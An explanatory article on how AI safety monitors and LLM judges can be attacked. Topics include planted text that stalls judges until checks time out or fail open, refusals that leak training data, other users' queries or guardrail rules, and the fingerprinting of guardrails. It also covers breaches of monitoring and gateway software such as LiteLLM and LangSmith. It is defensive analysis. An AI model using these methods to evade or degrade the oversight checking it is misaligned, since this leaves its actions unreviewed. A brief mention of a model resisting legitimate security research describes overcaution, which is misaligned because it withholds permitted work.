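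This attack is especially efficient against agents because text planted once can slow many checks. A judge that checks an agent reads web pages and files written by strangers, and it runs again before each action. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions and the judge normally needs two seconds for each, or 40 seconds in all. If the planted text stays in the input throughout and makes the judge's reasoning take 25 times as long, the total rises to almost 17 minutes.

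Ordinary traffic limits don't prevent this. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, contrast it with a conventional denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a service with many or very large requests. In this attack, a single request of normal size causes unusual amounts of computation. They compare it to older attacks that give a program an input chosen to make its search method extremely slow.

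In June 2026 Zhou and colleagues, most of them at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested this on a range of judges. They assumed an attacker who can put text where an agent may read it, but can't see the target judge's instructions or weights, choose the user's task or force the agent to open the page. They developed the attack texts on TS-Guard, an open judge with 8 billion parameters, then tried them on other models.

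The judges' reasoning became 13 times (Kimi K2.5) to 63 times (DeepSeek-V3.2) longer than it was for harmless text of the same length. The paper's summary says that tokens grew by this much on eight further models, but the detailed results are in characters, and one of the eight is TS-Guard itself. The effect is still large on the other seven. The Claude and GPT models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, are small and old by 2026 standards, so the figures may not apply to newer judges.

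Zhou and colleagues tested six earlier methods of slowing LLMs, only on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that they multiplied the amount of reasoning by at most 1.2. Many of those methods distract a model with an unrelated problem, but a judge mostly inspects such a problem rather than trying to solve it. Zhou and colleagues' own attack texts resemble part of a safety review, so the judge continues with what looks like its own task.

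They then attacked judges inside four agent systems and summarised the results as peak delays 18 to 148 times longer than normal, but two of the four figures measure tokens rather than time.

| Agent system | Reported peak | What the peak measures | Another figure from the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 36× | Tokens | 26× tokens on average |
| Several cooperating agents | 148× | Delay | 8× delay on average |
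| Web agent | 131× | Delay | 28× delay on average |
| Desktop agent | 18× | Tokens | 14× delay |

In the test with several agents, the longest single verdict took just over 12 minutes, but the averages are a better guide to what an operator should expect. The average increase in tokens was 12.3 times for healthcare tasks but 1.3 times for legal ones.

The desktop result also requires a stronger attacker than the paper describes. Zhou and colleagues report that planted text alone didn't make that judge reason at length, because it had learned to give short verdicts. They had to force it to keep writing past its normal stopping point, which requires control over how the operator runs it.

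A poisoned project file reportedly raises the time spent on checks for one coding-agent task from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. This looks like a projection, because fifteen actions at the normal 9.2 seconds each take 138 seconds, and multiplying that by the average increase in tokens gives just under an hour. The real delay could be shorter or longer. The file would stay in the project and affect every developer whose agent later read it. Some planted texts also made the judge rate ordinary actions as high-risk, so the same text could cause false alarms as well as delay.

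When several agents share a judge, an attack on one can delay the others. In one test, four worker agents sent their actions to a single judge, which handled them one at a time. When one worker had read a poisoned document, the others, which had not read it, waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work.

There appears to be no public record of an attack of this kind on a deployed agent's judge. ESET describes the nearest case, a malicious JavaScript package whose main file repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times. The repetition was apparently meant to fill the scanning model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, so that the model couldn't analyse the malicious code further down.

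### When time runs out

Zhou and colleagues tested a web agent on a simulated shopping site with both ways of handling an expired time limit, failing open and failing closed. The agent attempted ten tasks, such as searching for products and checking out, with a limit of 30 seconds on each verdict.

| Condition | Tasks completed (of 10) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 793 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 | 31,203 |
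| Attack, fail-open after 30 seconds | 6 | 2,409 |
| Attack, fail-closed after 30 seconds | 3 | 5,644 |

The limit cut the number of tokens by more than 80% in both cases. But when the system failed open, the delay led to missed checks. During the checkout task, the monitor timed out ten times in 11 steps, and the agent entered payment details and placed an order without any review. Failing closed caused an outage instead, because the system blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. Ten tasks are too few to rank the completion rates, and the apparent improvement under the fail-open rule is a difference of one task.

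An unchecked action isn't necessarily harmful, and in this test the user had wanted the order. To exploit a fail-open system, the attacker must also get the agent to attempt something harmful, perhaps with an injection on the same page. Zhou and colleagues saw part of this in their test with several agents, where the judge reached its output limit under sustained attack and let through malicious text that it would normally have blocked.

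The danger is greatest where the judge has replaced human approval, because a timeout then leaves nobody checking the agent.

The losses from failing open and failing closed can be very unequal, so Zhou and colleagues are too pessimistic in concluding that the attacker wins either way. If the judge times out when the office agent wants to open an invoice, failing open risks little. If it times out before a bank transfer, an hour's delay is usually better than paying a thief. The operator can choose a different rule for each kind of action, or pass the case to a person or a simpler check.

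The effect of a slow verdict also depends on how much delay the service can tolerate. A 20-second verdict might ruin a live conversation but go unnoticed in a report that runs overnight. Gu and colleagues argue that the increase in a model's computing time doesn't by itself determine whether the whole service fails. They also point to delays that accumulate over many steps and to resources that several users share. Zhou and colleagues' agents had both.

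### Remedies for exhaustion

Zhou and colleagues tested some of the obvious defences, but the more promising ones remain largely untested.

| Remedy | Did they test it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the text before the judge reads it | Yes | The filter missed the planted text |
| Limit tokens or time | Yes | Some checks end without a verdict |
| Use a more capable judge | Yes, with mixed results | It can still reason at length |
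| Use a classifier with a short, bounded output | In part | It can still raise false alarms |
| Give each agent its own queue | No | The poisoned agent still stalls |
| Give the judge less untrusted text | No | The judge loses context |
| Let a person review the case | No | People are slow and attackers can overload them |

The filter, a widely used classifier for prompt injection, scored familiar injections at 1.0 and the new texts below 0.001, probably because the new texts are fluent and resemble ordinary writing about safety. A filter trained on these texts might do better, but the attacker could then write different ones.

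A token limit is still useful because it keeps one request from occupying a judge indefinitely. The limit has to cover the judge's reasoning as well as its answer. Requiring a one-word verdict, for example, would achieve little if the judge could write thousands of hidden tokens first. Gu and colleagues distinguish between limiting the work that enters a computationally intensive stage and limiting the results that leave it, and only the first reliably saves computation.

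Zhou and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that more capable judges are more vulnerable because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. In the web test, the same text made GPT-4o-mini 27.6 times slower but DeepSeek-R1, a model designed to reason at length, only 6.9 times slower. Using a more capable judge isn't a dependable defence, but the evidence doesn't show that it increases the risk.

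Replacing a judge with a classifier that gives short outputs may protect a service from long delays but leave it exposed to false alarms. The desktop judge normally wrote about 170 tokens per check, and an operator could enforce a similar maximum. Llama Guard also gives short verdicts, but the texts Zhang and colleagues inserted made it refuse almost everything.

Separate queues would have protected the three workers that hadn't read the poisoned document, but they would require more computing capacity, some of it idle in normal use. They also wouldn't help much if every agent read the same document. In one of Zhou and colleagues' arrangements, a single document went to three specialist agents and triggered three separate checks.

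Removing untrusted text from the judge's input addresses the cause more directly. In the test with several agents, text planted in a tool's output made the judge 10.3 times slower on average, compared with 1.6 times for text in the user's instructions. Claude Code already withholds tool results from its judge, which should block the main route of attack unless the agent copies the text into a proposed action. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex does read tool outputs, so it may be more exposed. Zhou and colleagues attacked an open-source coding agent instead of either product because they couldn't see what the commercial judges wrote.

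Asking another model to summarise the text first is a less reliable version of this remedy. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents often removed parts of the planted text when they passed it on, but in one case an agent's reformatting made the judge's reasoning 151 times longer.

A person can see at once that a photograph of a street contains no violence, so an appeal to a human reviewer would be an easy remedy for Shi and colleagues' attack, and a service could wait for the outcome before suspending an account. Reviewing an agent's action takes longer because the reviewer has to work out what the user wanted. ESET warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and exploit the resulting delay. An operator who sends every timeout to a person would therefore need to limit how many cases one document or account can generate.

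## What a monitor's decisions reveal

An attacker can also learn from a monitor's verdicts without disrupting it. The attacker sends an input, sees whether the system refuses it, and infers something about the rule behind the refusal or the data the rule uses. Observable behaviour such as a refusal or a delay is called a side channel when it reveals information the system's owner didn't mean to disclose.

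How much a monitor's decisions reveal depends on what information it uses to make them. A classifier for violent text can reveal roughly what it classifies as violent, and usually little else. A filter that compares text with a secret list, a model's training data or other users' requests can also reveal that information.

Suppose a museum is planning an exhibition of 12 painters and wants to keep their names secret until spring. Its website has a chatbot, and a filter refuses any question that contains one of the names. A visitor asks about 200 painters, one at a time. If all 12 are among them, the chatbot refuses exactly 12 questions and the visitor has the full list. The visitor doesn't need to break into the system or be told why a question was refused.

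Now suppose the filter is less accurate and also refuses 5% of the other 188 names. The visitor gets about 21 refusals and can't tell which 12 the filter was meant to refuse, so a more accurate filter leaks more here. The visitor can also test only the names they think of, so a painter nobody would guess stays secret.

### Filters that reveal training data

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (September 2023) that AI systems can leak private data in much the same way. Their results describe the products of that time. Some of the attacks require only sending queries and reading the replies, while others also require adding examples to the training data. The attackers usually know what kind of filter the system has.

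LLMs sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, and some developers add a filter to block such passages. The filter's decisions depend on the training data. A passage that a perfect filter lets through wasn't in that data. If the system doesn't output a passage that the model would almost certainly have written, the passage was probably in the training data.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with such a filter. They took code added to a popular public project on known dates and checked which parts Copilot could reproduce with the filter on. It could reproduce all the code tested from after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around then. The test gave the wrong result for several earlier additions, but the date matched the training data cutoff of other OpenAI models. The test worked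 on a commercial product whose filter the researchers couldn't inspect, although the code was public and the date was harmless.

In their second experiment, a simulation, Debenedetti and colleagues built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and added to it 1,000 private keys of the kind used to log in to remote computers. The models had never trained on these keys, so any leak had to come from the filter. They recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 queries for each. The size of the model made little difference.

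Guessing a whole key at once would be hopeless, but the filter blocked any run of 20 tokens that matched its data, so the researchers could confirm a key in small pieces. Similarly, a lock with a four-digit code can take 10,000 attempts to open, but takes at most 40 if it clicks whenever a single digit is right. The attack also needed a known starting point, which was available because these keys all begin with the same standard line.

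Training the model more privately doesn't solve this. Differential privacy, the usual mathematical guarantee, limits how much one record can affect the result. In its simplest form, adding or removing a record may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most

e^ε

where a smaller ε means more privacy. The guarantee covers the training, but the filter runs afterwards and uses the original data. A single record can change the filter's verdict from "allow" to "block" with certainty, and no finite ε permits that.

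A filter that runs before training can also break the guarantee. Developers often remove duplicates from training data, partly to stop models memorising them. An attacker who can add near-copies of a photograph to the data can later test whether the developer removed them, and so learn whether the original was in the data. In one test, the training method guaranteed an ε of 1, but the whole system's ε was at least 7.5, which raises the permitted factor from 2.7 to at least about 1,800.

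In another test, without differential privacy, the attack identified 98% of the photographs that had been in the training data while wrongly identifying only one in 10,000 of the others. The best earlier attack identified 6.3% when the developer hadn't removed duplicates. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because models memorise repeated data much more readily. A monitor's leaks likewise have to be weighed against the harm it prevents.

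The way models prepare their input can also leak information. Researchers exploited the limit on how much text GPT-2 can read to recover the complete list of tokens it uses, including rare usernames from its training data. This took about 820 million queries, so the attack would be slow and conspicuous against a commercial service.

### Filters that reveal other people's queries

Some attacks on image classifiers submit the same picture many times with small changes until the classifier makes a mistake. A filter can catch this by storing past queries and rejecting new ones that are too similar to them. If it keeps a separate history for each user, though, an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Some designs therefore pool everyone's queries.

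Pooling data from many users can let one user learn what others have submitted. Anyone can submit a picture and infer from a rejection that somebody has already submitted nearly the same one. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on a published filter with 2,000 small photographs, 1,000 of which they had submitted earlier as if they were ordinary users. The filter rejected all 1,000 of those and none of the others.

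Despite the perfect score, an attacker can only ask about a picture if they already have a close copy of it, so they can't browse other users' pictures, and most private photographs are ruled out. Leaked documents and standard forms with only a few possible answers would be easier targets. Debenedetti and colleagues point out a similar risk in services that identify AI-written text by keeping a copy of every reply, because an outsider could check whether a given text was a reply to someone else.

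Later research found that another shared component, the prompt cache, can leak information between users. Many AI services use one to store part of the computation for recent prompts, so that a new prompt with the same beginning gets a faster response. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested commercial services and found that, where users share a cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent a similar prompt.

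Most providers now separate their caches by account or organisation, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). That removes the leak between customers as long as the provider can tell them apart. *CacheProbe* investigates a possible exception, the gateway service OpenRouter, which may send many customers' requests to a provider under shared credentials. These studies support the warning about pooled data, but a cache isn't a safety monitor, and the studies don't show that a commercial monitor has revealed one customer's queries to another.

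### Copying the rules and identifying the monitor

Even when a monitor holds no private data, its owner may want to keep its decision rule secret. Yao, Xia and colleagues approximated the decision rules of commercial guardrails from the systems' answers (*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, 2025). An attacker with a good copy of the rule could test inputs privately, without facing the service's query limits or account suspensions.

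An attacker may also want to know whether a refusal came from a separate monitor or from the model itself, because the two have different weaknesses. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, showed that an outsider can often tell by comparing the wording, accompanying technical codes, and timing of a system's responses to harmless and malicious prompts.

Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026), the security company's account of this study, describes tests on 162 systems, covering every combination of nine guardrails, six ways of reporting a block and three LLMs. With 40 prompts for each system, the researchers detected every guardrail and raised no false alarms on unguarded models. They could also identify the broad categories of content that a guardrail blocked. On new prompts, their method separated guardrail blocks from model refusals with an average score of 98% on F1, a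 measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

The result is strong for these test systems, but a live product may have several monitors whose signals overlap. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of reconnaissance works.

Response time could in principle reveal more than whether a guardrail fired. Khatri and colleagues write the total delay of a system with filters on both sides as

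L = T_pf + T_llm + T_rf + 2T_net

where T_pf, T_llm and T_rf are the times for the prompt filter, the model and the response filter, and T_net is the network delay for each filter. In an invented example without network delays, the prompt filter takes 0.05 seconds, the model 3 seconds and the response filter 0.2 seconds. A refusal after 0.05 seconds probably came from the prompt filter, because the model hadn't had time to write anything. One after 3.25 seconds probably came from the response filter.

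Gu and colleagues distinguish timing leaks from latency attacks, which slow a judge down. A timing leak requires no extra work from the system, and the attacker only has to measure the delay.

Mindgard measured timing directly and found that it helps distinguish a guardrail block from a model's refusal. Timing was less reliable than wording or technical codes, because an unguarded model may also respond quickly to a malicious prompt if it writes a short refusal. The idea that timing can also identify which of several monitors fired is an inference. Khatri and colleagues cite delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds for different guard models, a range wide enough to make some of them distinguishable. But busy servers and slow networks would obscure the differences, and two monitors with similar delays would look the same.

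### When a refusal points to a flaw

A refusal can also reveal something about the material a user submits. When security teams use LLMs to look for software vulnerabilities, the model or its monitor may refuse if the answer could help someone exploit one. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike on 28 October 2026, reports that these refusals can indicate problems in the code under review and presents this as a way for defenders to find and act on them. This is a vendor's own research, and independent tests would be needed to establish how often a refusal points to a real flaw.

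False alarms are likely. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet company tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The model sometimes resisted legitimate security research, even though this version lacked the additional safeguards of generally available models. Malware authors can also plant text that makes a model refuse.

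A noisy signal can still be useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 files contain a serious flaw, and the model refuses to review 40% of the flawed files and 4% of the sound ones. It refuses 20 flawed files and 38 sound ones. About a third of the refused files are flawed, compared with one in 20 overall, so a security team has good reason to examine them first. But the model doesn't refuse the other 30 flawed files, so the team can't treat the files it accepts as safe.

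An attacker who can read the same code, as anyone can with an open-source project, could use the same signal. The attacker still wouldn't get the explanation or a working attack, but could learn from the refusal where to look. Defenders can respond faster if they own the code and have access to a less restricted model, as Cloudflare did. The signal is more dangerous for open-source projects with few maintainers, because the maintainers may have less time than an attacker to follow it up.

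### What hiding the decision costs

One remedy is to give all refusals the same wording, technical codes and timing. This would remove most of the signals that Hackett and Garraghan used, provided the system also replaced the model's own refusals with the standard message. Uniform refusals wouldn't help the museum, because the visitor only needs to know that the chatbot refused.

Making response times uniform requires delaying the fast refusals. *Mirage* (2026), a defence against timing leaks from caches, pads response times this way and reports that more padding gives slightly better protection while adding a small, predictable delay. Padding might be even less disruptive for a monitor, since the delay would fall mainly on blocked requests.

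Uniform wording is harder on honest users. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine having a harmless or harmful motive and then rate chatbot replies. Replies that gave general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and the motive made almost no difference. The participants were rating prepared replies to requests they hadn't thought of themselves, so someone whose real work is blocked may react differently. They also preferred full answers even when the request was harmful, so their ratings indicate how annoying a reply is, not whether it is good safety policy.

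The vague replies in that study contained no explicit refusal, which might also make a block harder for an attacker to recognise. Honest users wouldn't recognise it either, so they couldn't appeal it. Agents can't easily find a safer route without knowing why they were blocked. The people who run them need explanations too, as the long search for the planted refusal string showed. Operators can avoid some of these problems by recording the exact reason in an internal log, even if the user sees a standard message.

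Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. At 1,000 queries a day, recovering one of Debenedetti and colleagues' private keys would take almost a year from one account, but only three or four days from 100 accounts. The same limit would not stop the museum's visitor, who needs 200 questions, or a test like Mindgard's, which needs 40. A limit low enough to stop them would interrupt many ordinary customers. Patient attackers can also spread their queries over time, although *Mirage* concludes that such attackers would do well against its own defence only under several unrealistic assumptions.

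Delayed enforcement makes it harder to connect a penalty with the query that caused it. A service might answer normally, review the account later and suspend it after several violations. However, harmful answers reach the user in the meantime. An innocent customer may also learn of a suspension days later and not know which request to explain.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest a related change, in which the pooled query filter could wait for a random number of similar queries before rejecting one, so that a single rejection would no longer prove that someone else had submitted the picture. They didn't test this. It would probably make the attacker's conclusions less certain without removing the leak, and it would let through more queries from a real attack before the filter responded.

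Keeping a separate history for each user stops one user's queries from affecting another's verdict. It also avoids creating a single store of everyone's queries that an intruder could steal. But an attacker with many accounts then looks like many unrelated customers, which is why developers began pooling queries. A service could keep inline checks separate for each user and pool data only for later review by staff. That would hide most of the information from outsiders, but staff could still see customers' queries, and coordinated attacks would continue until staff caught them.

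A service can adopt any of these remedies and still give some reasons for its decisions. For an ordinary safety rule, it can usually name the category, such as violence, and offer human review. The category helps an honest user see what went wrong, and an attacker probably knows it already. A numerical score is riskier to disclose because it shows whether a change in wording brought the request closer to the threshold.

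A list is harder to keep secret when users can appeal refusals. If the museum's less accurate filter refused 21 names and its staff reversed every mistaken refusal, a visitor who appealed all 21 would learn which 12 were on the list. The museum would do better to have the chatbot decline all questions about future exhibitions, whichever painter they mention, and answer questions about the painters' lives and work as usual. The chatbot could then explain its refusals, because they would no longer depend on the list.

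## Logs, gateways and the software monitors run on

An intruder who broke into the museum's monitoring software could read the list of secret names directly, without having to work them out from refusals as the visitor did. The intruder could also read everything visitors had typed into the chatbot.

Monitoring software is worth breaking into because it has to copy prompts and replies for later review, and it often holds API keys, the long passwords that let a company's programs use a provider's AI models at the company's expense. Some of the text it processes comes from attackers. One installation may serve many applications, so a single break-in can expose them all. LangSmith, which developers use to record and inspect what their AI applications do, handles nearly a billion events a day, according to Miggo Security, a company that looks for software flaws.

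Many companies attach their monitors to a gateway, a program that relays requests from their applications to several model providers. LiteLLM is a popular gateway rather than a safety monitor, but it has built-in guardrails and developers often attach monitoring to it. The security firm NetSPI points out in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* that such a gateway handles the keys for every provider it connects to, so an intruder can get them all at once.

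### Where one conversation is stored

Suppose the office agent from the earlier example sends its requests through a gateway, and the company also uses an outside guardrail and a tracing service, which keeps a step-by-step record (a trace) of what the agent did. By the time the accountant receives the invoice total, copies of the conversation could be in eight places.

| Place | What it may contain | Who can probably read it |
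|---|---|---|
| The agent's history | The request, the invoices and the reply | The employee and the agent's developers |
| The gateway's log | Prompts, replies, costs and technical headers | Gateway administrators |
| The guardrail's log | The text it checked and its verdict | The guardrail's operator |
| The trace store | Every step, with the content of each tool call | Developers |
| The telemetry system | Trace data copied for performance checks | Much of the engineering staff |
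| The review queue | Exchanges that a monitor flagged | Reviewers |
| The model provider's log | Prompts and replies | Some of the provider's staff |
| Backups | Older copies of any of these | Backup administrators |

This example is hypothetical, and many real setups keep fewer copies. In it, deleting the conversation from the agent's history would leave the other seven copies in place. An operator can find out where copies are kept by running a test conversation that contains a made-up account number and then searching every system for that number.

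The trace store is often the most sensitive of these. According to Miggo Security, traces may retain database queries, customer records and source code even when the developer has hidden some inputs and outputs.

### Flaws that exposed conversations

Until December 2025, an attacker could take over a LangSmith account if its owner visited a malicious web page while logged in. Part of LangSmith let developers connect to a server of their choice, and it sent the user's login token to that server without checking the address. The token expired after five minutes, which was long enough to read traces, change settings or delete projects.

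Miggo Security reported this flaw, CVE-2026-25750, on 1 December. LangChain, the company that runs LangSmith, fixed its cloud service by 15 December, although Miggo Security's account also gives the 20th. LangChain released a patch on 20 December for customers who run their own copies. LangSmith now accepts only server addresses that the account's owner has approved. LangChain's advisory of 7 January 2026 reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Because the cloud service is hosted centrally, the flaw exposed all cloud customers at once, but LangChain could protect them all with one fix. Customers with their own copies stayed exposed until they upgraded.

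Developers can limit the damage from such a break-in by redacting sensitive text before the monitoring service stores it. LangSmith had a setting for this, but it missed streamed replies, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. LangSmith's software removed text from two fields of each record, "inputs" and "outputs". When a model streamed its reply piece by piece, the software also saved every token in a third field, "events", so the store still contained the whole reply.

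OSV published the entry in April 2026 and rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.3 out of 10. The entry includes no reports of exploitation, but the setting failed even without an attacker. LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.5.19 of its JavaScript software and version 0.7.31 of its Python software. OSV lists all earlier versions as affected, so the flaw probably existed while the account takeover was still possible. If so, an intruder could have read replies that the account's owner believed LangSmith had never stored.

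A safer design would send the store only the fields that a developer has approved. The contents of any field added later would stay out of the store until someone approved that field.

Redaction can also break the service it protects. In August 2026, LiteLLM's developers changed the gateway to mask credentials in its records of failed requests. The masking code roughly doubled the size of each record at every retry, so after 20 retries a record would be about a million times its original size. LiteLLM reports that one customer's gateway ran out of memory repeatedly between 7 and 9 September, with a single process using 61 gigabytes. The problem occurred only when a model provider kept returning errors while the database was unreachable. Redaction is still worthwhile, but developers need to test it under failure conditions as well as in normal use.

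### Flaws that exposed keys

Langfuse, an open-source alternative to LangSmith, stores the keys it uses to call AI models. From version 3.68.0 until the fix in 3.167.0, an ordinary project member could obtain keys that only more senior users were supposed to control. Rapid7, a security company, attributes this to a missing permission check. Members could edit a connection to a model provider, and Langfuse reused the stored key even if they changed the connection's destination. An outsider couldn't exploit the flaw, CVE-2026-41487, without first gaining access to the project.

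Langfuse's *Responsible Disclosure* credits three people with reporting the flaw. It also lists later fixes for two similar mistakes, in which Langfuse kept a stored secret after someone changed the address of a web service or a storage system. The first fix evidently addressed only one instance of a more general problem. A better rule is to tie every secret to its destination and ask for the secret again if the destination changes. Giving the monitoring system its own key, with a spending limit and no other permissions, would also limit the damage if the key were stolen.

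Another flaw on Langfuse's list could let a key keep working after its owner revoked it, because of an error in how Langfuse updated its cache. An operator who replaces a stolen key should therefore check that the old one no longer works.

Langfuse also fixed flaws in how it handled untrusted data. Specially written labels in incoming records could interfere with the program, and a flaw in its LLM-judge feature could let an attacker overload the service. Running the part of a monitor that reads untrusted records separately, with no keys in it, limits this kind of damage because an attacker who takes control of that part can't steal the keys.

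Keys can also end up in logs by accident. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that its guardrail logging could record authorization headers, which carry the sender's key, if a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request along with its verdict. LiteLLM saved everything the guardrail returned, so the keys could appear in its spending log and in telemetry. This could happen even if the guardrail judged every request correctly. The company fixed the problem but listed its duration as "unknown". If LiteLLM had accepted only a verdict and a short reason from the guardrail, it would not have saved the rest of the request.

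The gateway component vllm-orchestrator-gateway had a simpler version of this flaw, CVE-2026-15574. Rapid7 reports that it wrote all incoming authorization headers and full chats to permanent logs. Anyone allowed to read those logs could take a user's key and act as that user. This is better evidence about gateways than about guardrails, because Rapid7 doesn't describe the component as a safety monitor. Rapid7 also doesn't mention a fix or any exploitation.

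### From a security scanner to a malicious gateway

These flaws were mistakes in the software's own code. In March 2026, attackers instead added malware to LiteLLM after breaking into a security tool that its developers used.

The tool was Trivy, which scans software for known weaknesses. Attackers had broken into its project in late February. The maintainers disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced their credentials over several days. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the attackers may have used a still-valid old credential to steal the new ones.

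On 19 March the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy. They also replaced the code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of an add-on that runs Trivy automatically. A developer who requested an old, trusted version by its label could then receive malware, because anyone with the project owners' credentials can point a label at different code. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634* estimates that the malicious add-on was available for about 12 hours. OSV advises developers to identify the add-on by its hash instead of its label. The hash is computed from the add-on's contents and changes if anyone alters them.

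LiteLLM's release pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions, ran the Trivy scanner without pinning it to a specific version. According to the company's explanation in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore steal credentials it did not need.

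On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. Both versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when someone used the gateway part of the package, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even during installation.

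The malware was discovered because a programming mistake made it keep starting new copies of itself. An engineer at FutureSearch found it while investigating a frozen laptop (FutureSearch, 2026). The company reported the package to PyPI, which quarantined it. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway and everything it needs, were unaffected because the image pinned its components to specific versions.

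Accounts of the exposure differ by a factor of almost four.

| Account | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are the most reliable because it runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. They are also consistent with each other. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or only 68,000 across all versions in 40 minutes. The first report reached PyPI 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58, which is later than the 11:25 quarantine time FutureSearch gives. FutureSearch's download count may still be right for the 46 minutes it covers.

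These figures don't show how many victims there were, because an automated build system may download the same package many times and one stolen password may expose several companies. FutureSearch treats 23,142 installations of version 1.82.8 as 23,142 separate environments, but its download data can't establish that.

Operators checking for exposure should use the longest window. LiteLLM treats any unpinned installation before 16:00 UTC as suspect because it had finished removing the packages by then. The search scripts published with its notice stop at 12:44 by default, so they miss later installations unless operators extend the time range.

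### What would have limited the LiteLLM attacks

Dholakia and Jaff describe how LiteLLM's maintainers planned to address each cause. The maintainers would run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a malicious scanner couldn't reach the publishing credentials. They would also replace permanent credentials with temporary ones and pin the pipeline's tools to specific versions.

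Users could have protected themselves by pinning, which means specifying the exact version to install. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. PyPI recommends using a lock file, which records the version and hash of every component, and waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions, since PyPI removed them within hours.

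Waiting to install updates also delays urgent repairs, so some update tools make an exception for security fixes. The March malware was discovered because it froze a user's computer. If everyone waited, discovery would depend on the researchers who scan new packages.

FutureSearch argued that the attack would have failed if LiteLLM had used Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that accepts releases only from a project's approved pipeline, which authenticates with temporary credentials. This is a reasonable claim about the March attack, because the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. LiteLLM later adopted the feature and began signing its container images so that users could check where they came from.

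On 21 October 2026, attackers got LiteLLM's pipeline to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM says the attackers had to defeat several independent security controls, so its security improvements had probably made an attack harder. A signature proves only that a release came from the pipeline, not that it is safe. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, which could be stolen, but a compromised pipeline could still sign malware.

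Users who had pinned an earlier version were also protected in October, since LiteLLM says all earlier versions were safe. Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026) reports that the malware also reached the container images labelled "latest" and "main-stable", which change with each release. Tetrate sells a rival gateway, but both attacks support its advice to pin the image by hash.

### When security products weakened web connections

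In conventional security, too, inspecting traffic has exposed it to new attacks. Browsers encrypt their connections to websites, which prevents outsiders from reading them but also hides malware from a company's security products. Some products therefore intercept the connection, decrypt and inspect the traffic, and send it on through their own encrypted connection.

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured how often HTTPS connections were intercepted and whether the replacement connection was as secure as the original. They examined nearly eight billion connections to three services. Each browser sets up encryption in a characteristic way, so a connection labelled as coming from Firefox but set up differently had probably passed through another product.

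| Service | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections that became less secure | Share of all connections weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% | 3.9% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% | 2.0% |
| Cloudflare, US connections | 10.9% | 54% | 5.9% |

Interception modestly improved security for some old browsers, but between 10% and 40% of intercepted connections offered encryption methods that attackers already knew how to break.

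Durumeric and colleagues then tested individual products. With default settings, 11 of 12 devices for company networks exposed connections to known attacks, and 18 of 20 products installed on users' own computers reduced security. Some products used encryption software years out of date, and others used their own badly written encryption code.

These results show that a product can weaken the security of the traffic it inspects even when its detection works perfectly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA explains in *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* that the user's computer can check only its connection to the inspection product, so it has to rely on the product to check the website. The results don't show that the products did more harm than good, because the study didn't measure how much malware they stopped.

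An application that uses an AI gateway depends on the gateway to connect securely to the model provider. The application can check that it has reached the gateway, but it can't check the gateway's connection to the provider. The gateway's operator therefore has to test that second connection and keep its encryption software up to date. A monitor that reads a copy of the traffic leaves the original connection in place, but the copy also has to be protected.

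### When a monitor's update stopped millions of computers

A monitor can also cause damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon sensor, which watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the outage disrupted hospitals and airlines. The update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

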